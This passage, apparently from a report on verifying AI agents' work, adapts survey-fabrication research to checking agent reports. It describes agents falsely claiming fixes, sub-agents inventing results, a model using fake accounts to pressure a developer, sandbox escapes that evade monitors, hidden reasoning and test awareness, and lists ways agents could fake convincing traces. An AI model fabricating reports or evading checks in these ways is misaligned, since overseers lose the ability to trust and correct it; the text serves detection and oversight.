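In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at 18 of these papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these errors. Re-running whichever experiment produced the number can miss these errors too, so the checker has to start from the experiment that the paper describes.

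Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built an automatic checker that tries to match each number with the right source. People agreed with 78 of the 85 matches it confirmed, but they could trace more than half of the numbers it failed to confirm. Treating every unconfirmed number as false would therefore wrongly flag many honest reports. When a second AI judge regraded 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first, so the totals from *Into the Unknown* depend partly on the judge.

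Another agent can sometimes check the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five cases in which sub-agents invented or misrepresented results. The agent coordinating them had instructions to double-check their work, and it caught all five before the final draft.

### When a re-run gives a different answer

A re-run can give a different result even if the agent did the work it claims. Suppose an agent trains a program to recognise images and reports 84.1 per cent accuracy, but a re-run gives 83.6. Training involves random choices, so the checker should repeat it several times and see whether 84.1 falls within the normal range. If the agent recorded its random seed, the number that determines those choices, the checker can reuse it to remove much of the variation.

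The problem is worse when a model makes judgements during the step. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) notes that a language model can reach different results when it repeats an analysis, just as teams of human researchers can with the same data. Where possible, the checker should re-run the code the agent wrote rather than ask a model to redo the analysis.

Web pages change. If a museum switches to winter hours after the agent's visit, an honest report of its closing time will look false. The checker should compare the report with the page text in the harness log or an archived copy.

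Some actions should never be repeated on the live system. Repeating a refund could pay the customer twice, and repeating an email step would send the email again. The checker can instead try the action on a copy of the system or look in the existing database for the effects of the original action.

Leftovers from the first run can cause the opposite error, making failed work appear successful. For example, a package or setting from an earlier attempt might make an incomplete set-up work. *HerAgent* (2026), a system for agents that install and configure software, therefore repeats the whole set-up in a clean container.

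### How many runs to check

A random sample of re-runs can reveal whether fabrication is common without the cost of checking everything. If a share q of many runs is fabricated and the checker re-runs n of them, the chance of picking at least one fabricated run is:

chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fraction q of the runs is fabricated, the chance that all n runs the checker repeats are genuine is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 5 per cent fabricated and 20 re-runs, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The checker therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one fabricated run, provided that a re-run always exposes fabrication.

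| Share of runs fabricated | Chance that 20 re-runs include one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 3.5% | 1,663 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

Twenty clean re-runs are weak evidence of honesty. If 14 per cent of all runs were fabricated, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in 20. The total number of runs hardly affects this, as long as it is much larger than the sample. To catch rare fabrication, it makes sense to use some re-runs on flagged work and choose the rest at random.

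Re-runs do not always expose fabrication. If they expose only a share d of the fabricated runs they examine, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ. With 5 per cent of runs fabricated and d at one half, that chance falls from 64 to 40 per cent for 20 re-runs. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses the same reasoning to audit companies that may secretly change how they run a model. If a company cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the audit detects only 1 per cent of the affected requests it examines, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching the company, a tiny share of the billions of requests a large service may handle.

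### Planting tasks with known answers

Planted tasks with known outcomes can measure d, just as they can test a suspicion score. If agents falsely report success on 50 planted tasks and the check catches 40 of those false reports, d is about 0.8 for tasks of that kind.

*Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair faulty computer systems, includes one task altered so that an outside process restores a database fault about once a second, which makes a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Checks on the actual system caught all 11 false reports, although with so few cases the true catch rate could be as low as about 76 per cent.

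The agents' tool outputs suggest that they were overconfident rather than knowingly lying. In every false report, the agent had tested its repair in the brief moment before the fault returned, and the test had succeeded. A checker that tested the database only once could have made the same mistake.

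## What happens when the worker knows about the checks

A check that works well on people who have never heard of it can fail once they learn what it detects. Castorena and colleagues caught interviewers who had tried to dodge location checks, but could not count the ones who succeeded. Measuring how much accuracy a detector loses requires telling people how it works and paying them to beat it. Birnbaum (2012) did this with students in *Algorithmic Approaches to Detecting Interviewer Fabrication in Surveys*.

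### An experiment with paid fabricators

Birnbaum recruited 28 students at the University of Washington to interview other students about their study habits. The questionnaire ran on Android phones and had 44 questions, 17 of which appeared only after certain answers. In about a month, the recruits interviewed 256 people and invented another 448 interviews.

The students made up interviews in three rounds. In the first, before they had interviewed anyone, Birnbaum asked them to pretend to interview five different people and let them think it was practice. They then spent a week on real interviews. When they came back for the second round, Birnbaum told them that the study was about detecting fabrication and offered $10, usually to whoever in the session produced the most convincing fakes. Before the third round, which had the same $10 offer, each student received an email naming the three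 features that had best given away their own fakes, such as spending too little time on screens they were meant to read aloud.

In the second and third rounds, the students had 40 minutes to invent four to ten interviews, which was enough time to match the pace of real ones.

Birnbaum had changed the interviewing software to log and timestamp every move to another question, scroll, selected answer and change of text. Suppose a question appears at 10:00:00. The interviewer selects "yes" at 10:00:07, switches to "no" at 10:00:09 and moves on at 10:00:10. The log then shows 10 seconds on the question, 7 seconds before the first entry, and two edits.

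The logs yielded 641 features of this kind. Of these, 209 described a single question, including the answer itself, and 22 described the whole interview, such as the total amount of scrolling. The other 410 compared an interview with the same interviewer's usual work. If an interviewer normally waits 6 seconds before the first entry, with a standard deviation of 2, an interview with a wait of 3 seconds scores −1.5.

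A random forest then learned to separate real interviews from invented ones. It combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts interviews by a series of simple tests on the features. The table shows its accuracy on interviews not used in training. The last column is calculated from the number of real and invented interviews in each test.

| Round | All features | All except timing | Answers only | Calling every interview real |
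|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no explanation | 92% | 82% | 80% | 66% |
| Second: told the purpose, $10 prize | 89% | 70% | 64% | 59% |
| Third: personal feedback, $10 prize | 87% | 75% | 63% | 63% |

By the third round, the answers alone no longer helped identify invented interviews. The classifier that relied on them caught 2 of 28 and was no more accurate than calling every interview real. With the process data, it caught 22 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 4 of the 47 real interviews.

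The fall from 92 to 87 per cent may be due to chance, since it is the difference between 6 mistakes in 71 interviews and 10 in 75. The experiment rules out a collapse but is too small to measure a modest decline.

The sharp fall in the "answers only" column has more than one possible cause. In the first round, the students had not yet met a respondent, and they overestimated how often other students went to tutors. By the second round, most had done about ten real interviews and knew what typical answers looked like. They could also now win a prize, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of motive and experience.

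### What the feedback changed

The emails named 84 features in all, three for each student. In 71 of the 84 cases, the student's average moved in the right direction in the next round, compared with about 42 expected by chance. The students clearly understood the feedback and acted on it.

The two timing features that the emails could name also became worse at identifying fakes. Between the second and third rounds, the correlation between fabrication and the median time per question weakened from −0.65 to −0.39. For time spent on the screens meant for reading aloud, it weakened from −0.41 to −0.13. The emails could not name the total delay before the first entry, and its correlation weakened only from −0.66 to −0.56. Some students may have lingered on a question after answering it, which lengthens the time per question but not the delay.

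However, four of the nine features that the emails could name became stronger signs of fabrication in the third round. The correlation for the number of follow-up questions triggered, for example, went from −0.15 to −0.26. Each student had heard about only three of the nine features, and some may have neglected the rest.

An email told one student that he answered too quickly, wrote too little and triggered too few follow-up questions. In the next round, he changed his answer to a single question 13 times in a row, switching between "yes", "no" and "maybe". Birnbaum suspects he was filling time. The changes exposed him because frequent changes were another sign of fabrication, which the email had not mentioned.

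Correcting one feature sometimes seems to have improved another by accident. Fabricators scrolled noticeably less than real interviewers in the first round, but by the third the difference had disappeared. Birnbaum guesses that students who had been told to slow down began to scroll as they pretended to read the questions aloud. Acting out the whole interview corrects many features at once, but it takes about as long as conducting a real one.

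### Limits of the experiment

The biggest reservation is that Birnbaum trained a new classifier on each round's fakes. The third-round classifier was therefore trained on examples of how people fabricate after feedback, including other fakes by the same students. A survey organisation would usually have only old cases, from before its interviewers learned about the checks. Birnbaum did not report how well a classifier trained on the first round would have done on the third.

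Another of Birnbaum's tests suggests that it might have performed poorly. An algorithm that looks for interviews unlike their neighbours, and needs no examples of fabrication, was only marginally better than chance at detecting the second- and third-round fakes, though it had done better on the first round.

The setting was also artificial. Students invented several interviews in a row in a laboratory, for a small prize and with no job to lose. Birnbaum points out that ten interviews may not be enough practice for realistic fabrication, so experienced interviewers could be harder to catch. But the classifier could not use GPS data, which might have helped, because all the fabrication took place in one location.

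*Using behavioral data to identify interviewer fabrication in surveys* (2013) reports slightly different figures, with an accuracy of up to 96 per cent, and 86 per cent when the fabricators knew about the method and had a reason to avoid detection. The figures probably differ because the paper used different test data. Birnbaum had left 163 interviews out of the dissertation's tests to save them for later publications.

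### When faking pays

The students had $10 to win and nothing to lose, whereas a working interviewer has to consider the risk. On the principal-agent account, inventing an interview pays when:

effort saved > cost of a convincing trace + (chance of detection × penalty)

An interviewer who invents an interview saves all the effort the real one would have required, but has to spend some effort producing a convincing trace. In a hypothetical example, a real interview takes 30 minutes of travel and 60 minutes of questions. Dismissal would be equivalent to 2,000 minutes of work for the interviewer and the chance of detection is 1 per cent, so the expected penalty is 20 minutes.

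| What the organisation records | Cost of a convincing trace | Trace plus expected penalty | Result of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Saves 60 minutes |
| Answers and timestamps | 60 minutes | 80 minutes | Saves 10 minutes |
| Answers, timestamps and location | 90 minutes | 110 minutes | Costs 20 minutes more than the interview |

Doubling the chance of detection to 2 per cent would also make faking unprofitable in the second row, without any location data. Random re-interviews can raise the chance of detection however good the trace looks.

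The example holds the chance of detection fixed, but in practice a careless trace makes detection more likely. A calculating interviewer would weigh the effort of faking a more careful trace against the lower risk of being caught. Effort also involves more than time. An interviewer may prefer sitting in a car for an hour to questioning a hostile stranger, so faking could still be worthwhile in the last row.

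Birnbaum's emails made it easier for the students to produce a convincing trace because they no longer had to guess which features mattered. An organisation therefore has good reason to keep the details of its checks private. It can still announce that it checks, which may deter some people. *The Audio Check* reports that recordings in a Nigerian survey exposed wholesale fabrication in 14 per cent of interviews and, with regular feedback to interviewers, prevented further fabrication.

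Deterrence does not always work, however. The Venezuelan interviewers knew that colleagues had lost their jobs for fabrication, and 46 of the 79 still did it. They may have underestimated the risk of being caught, or the work may have been so dangerous and unpleasant that even a high risk seemed worth taking.

### Survey answers written by AI

Respondents can now also save effort by asking a chatbot to write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied which process data still reveal this. In the summer of 2025, they paid 250 people on two online work platforms to answer a survey about drones and privacy. Their software recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting, mouse activity, browser tab switches and the time taken.

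Pasted text was the most useful evidence. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted a similar amount from elsewhere, and people who pasted at least once for every open question. They also flagged anyone who admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, these rules flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 84 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

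One participant pasted a passage that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's interface, and deleted those words before submitting the answer, so only the log showed where the text had come from.

Other process data did much worse:

- **Time:** suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but a check for unusually fast responses would clearly have missed most of them.
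- **Mouse clicks:** the two groups were almost identical.
- **Tab switches:** a rule based on frequent switching agreed with the main rules for 80 per cent of participants. Only 46 of the 199 people in this comparison were suspects, so calling everyone honest would have scored 77 per cent.

A respondent could avoid the paste check by retyping the chatbot's answer by hand. Xu and Malkin doubt that many do, because retyping would take as long as answering the survey. The check works because evading it saves no effort, so it would stop working if software could do the retyping convincingly.

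Blocking the paste function had mixed results. Xu and Malkin tried this on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used AI. They also found that 29 per cent gave poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. Keystroke data were missing for 7 of the 51 participants, which had not happened in any other group. The missing data may be a sign that these participants switched off the script that blocked pasting, because the same script recorded their typing.

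The study has no independent record of who used AI, so the error rates of its paste rules are unknown. The only partial confirmation is that 17 of the 19 people who admitted using AI in the ordinary Mechanical Turk survey had also triggered the rules. But some people in that survey may have been clicking at random, and everyone on Prolific denied using AI, including those whose pasting looked suspicious. The rules also can't distinguish an answer that AI invented from one it only polished.

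In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three AI agents that can operate a web browser. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so the existing rules for detecting human cheats would catch it. Claude's agent entered text without triggering any keyboard events, although the log still recorded mouse movements. Its trace was easy to tell from a human's, but the existing rules did not cover this difference. Google's Gemini agent refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts.

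When asked, the agents also disclosed the use of AI in 61 of 63 completed surveys. Telling them to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. On the ordinary survey, Claude completed 3 of 10 attempts instead of 5, and Perplexity completed 2 instead of 10. The test was small, the agents' makers have probably updated them since, and Xu and Malkin did not instruct the agents to lie about being AI.

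### What it costs an agent to leave a convincing trace

An agent doesn't get bored or lose its job, so the terms of the inequality have to be redefined. Its gain from a false report is whatever extra reward such reports earned in training. When a task is impossible and honest work earns nothing, even an elaborate fabrication could be worth the effort. The agent is penalized only if the grader detects the fabrication and marks it down.

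Training tends to strengthen whatever behaviour earned more reward, so the inequality is a reasonable guide to what training will encourage, even though an agent probably does not work through the calculation before each report. This is an inference from how training works, since nobody seems to have measured the quantities in the inequality for agents.

Agents can evade checks by adding activity that resembles work, doing an easier task that leaves a similar trace, inventing results that fit together, altering the record, or persuading the person or model that reads it. Earlier examples include programs that returned stored answers, agents that replaced timing functions, and confident closing messages that AI judges accepted. Some of these agents may not have intended to evade anything.

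The cost of evasion depends on the kind of evidence the checker uses. The ranking below is also an inference.

| Evidence | What a convincing fake requires | Likely cost to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pace: run time, number of steps, tokens used | Extra waiting or extra text | Very low |
| Consistency: results, files and later steps that agree with one another | Invented details that fit everything else the checker can inspect | Grows with every further detail, sometimes to the cost of the real work |
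| Records held by others: a bank's ledger, a signed receipt | Control over the other party's system, or its cooperation | High, unless the agent already has access |

Pace was the best single clue in Birnbaum's experiment, but an agent can pad its run time at almost no cost.

Several pieces of evidence that must agree are harder to fake than one. Suppose an agent claims to have trained an image classifier that reaches 84 per cent accuracy. It can write a plausible table of results in seconds. But if the checker also asks for the classifier and tests it on new images, the classifier has to score about 84 per cent on those too. The agent would have to train a working classifier, which is the job it claimed to have done. A fabricator has to think of each way the evidence should match, which happens automatically when the work is real.

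The student who corrected his pace and forgot his edits shows how hard this is for people. It may be easier for language models, which can write long, coherent text quickly and don't get tired. A checker should therefore prefer connections that depend on real computation to ones that depend only on a plausible account.

Records held by others are the hardest to fake because the agent cannot write them directly. It would have to break into or trick the service that holds them, and other security measures may detect that. This protection depends on the other party being independent of the agent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a safety test in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving its code. An agent that can open accounts could also use them to confirm its own claims, so a checker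 should find out who controls an account before relying on what it confirms.

### Monitors that see only actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well recent models evade a monitor that reads their actions but not their reasoning. This closely resembles checking a tool log, although the agents were trying to break out of a sandbox (an environment that restricts what they can do) rather than fake a report. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

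凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that in the simulated sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Perhaps a longer series of actions is harder to disguise, just as it is harder for a fabricator to keep many details consistent.

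The same tests suggest that a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable source of evidence. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results do not show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

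If a model can plan a false report without writing the plan down, a checker will not find the plan in the model's written reasoning. The tool log would still show which calls the harness executed.

### Training against a detector

Birnbaum emailed people to tell them what had given them away, and rewarded them for changing it. A developer could do something similar to a model, on a far larger scale, by including a fabrication detector in the grader. Runs that the detector flags would score lower, so training would favour behaviour that avoids flags.

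An agent can avoid flags by doing the work or by leaving a more convincing trace, and a developer cannot tell from a fall in flags which it has learned. Suppose there are no false alarms, and a detector flags 80 of an agent's 100 fabricated runs before training but only 8 runs afterwards. The agent may now be fabricating only about 10 runs, with the detector still catching 80 per cent of them, or it may still be fabricating 100 and hiding them well enough that the detector catches only 8 per cent.

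*Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that models can learn to hide what they are processing from monitors of their internal activity, including monitors not used in training. The researchers deliberately trained for this, so the result shows that this kind of concealment is possible, but not that ordinary training causes it.

Most tests of lie detectors have not applied such pressure. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluated detectors on models told to lie and on 13 specially trained models, which admitted their hidden behaviour in their private reasoning but denied it when asked. It did not train any model against the detectors and calls doing so an important next step. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it. Asking such a model whether it has just lied can work extremely well. A detector's score on these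 models may be a poor guide to how well it would detect lies from a model that has learned to lie consistently.

Tentative evidence suggests that concealment takes a model extra effort. *Rift* (2026) measured how complex the internal activity of two small models was, and found it lowest when they told the truth, higher when they lied and highest when they lied under instructions to avoid suspicion. However, those instructions made the prompt longer, which can raise the measure by itself. Even if the effect is real, the extra effort would not necessarily appear in token counts or run times.

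It is probably safest to use a detector to measure fabrication after training and keep it out of the reward. Even then, a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest flags is partly selecting for concealment. It helps to keep a second check out of both training and the choice between versions. Re-runs are a good candidate because, for many tasks, an agent that learns to pass them has learned to do the work.

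Developers can also make fabrication less rewarding by giving the agent some credit for honestly reporting failure. This reduces the left side of the inequality, whereas a detector only adds to the right side. This credit also gives the agent no new reason to hide anything.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave well only when it believes someone is checking, as the German interviewers did when the laptop was recording. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. In Anthropic's audits, cheema notes, awareness of a test appeared to shape the model's choices in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

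Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

It is hard to tell how much knowing about the checks changes a model's behaviour. After Mythos 5 used fake accounts in a test, newer Claude models behaved better in repeats of the scenario. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The difference matters because only better training would carry over to work that the model believes is real.

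When an agent can easily tell that it is being tested, bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. By the same logic, an agent that fabricates results in an obvious test should worry its users, but honest reporting in the same test is much weaker evidence about how the agent behaves elsewhere.

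Planted tasks with known answers can give misleading results if agents recognise them. If agents report honestly only on those tasks, the measured rate of fabrication will be too low. If they hide fabrication more carefully on those tasks, the detector will look worse than it is. Planted tasks should therefore resemble ordinary work as closely as possible. One option is to reuse real tasks whose results the checker has already confirmed.

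Random re-runs of ordinary work largely avoid the problem because the checker can choose the runs after the agent has finished. The agent cannot tell while it works which runs will be checked, much as the Venezuelan interviewers could not tell which questions their devices would record. An agent might still behave differently if it learns that re-runs are common, but to benefit it would have to report honestly on every run the checker might choose.
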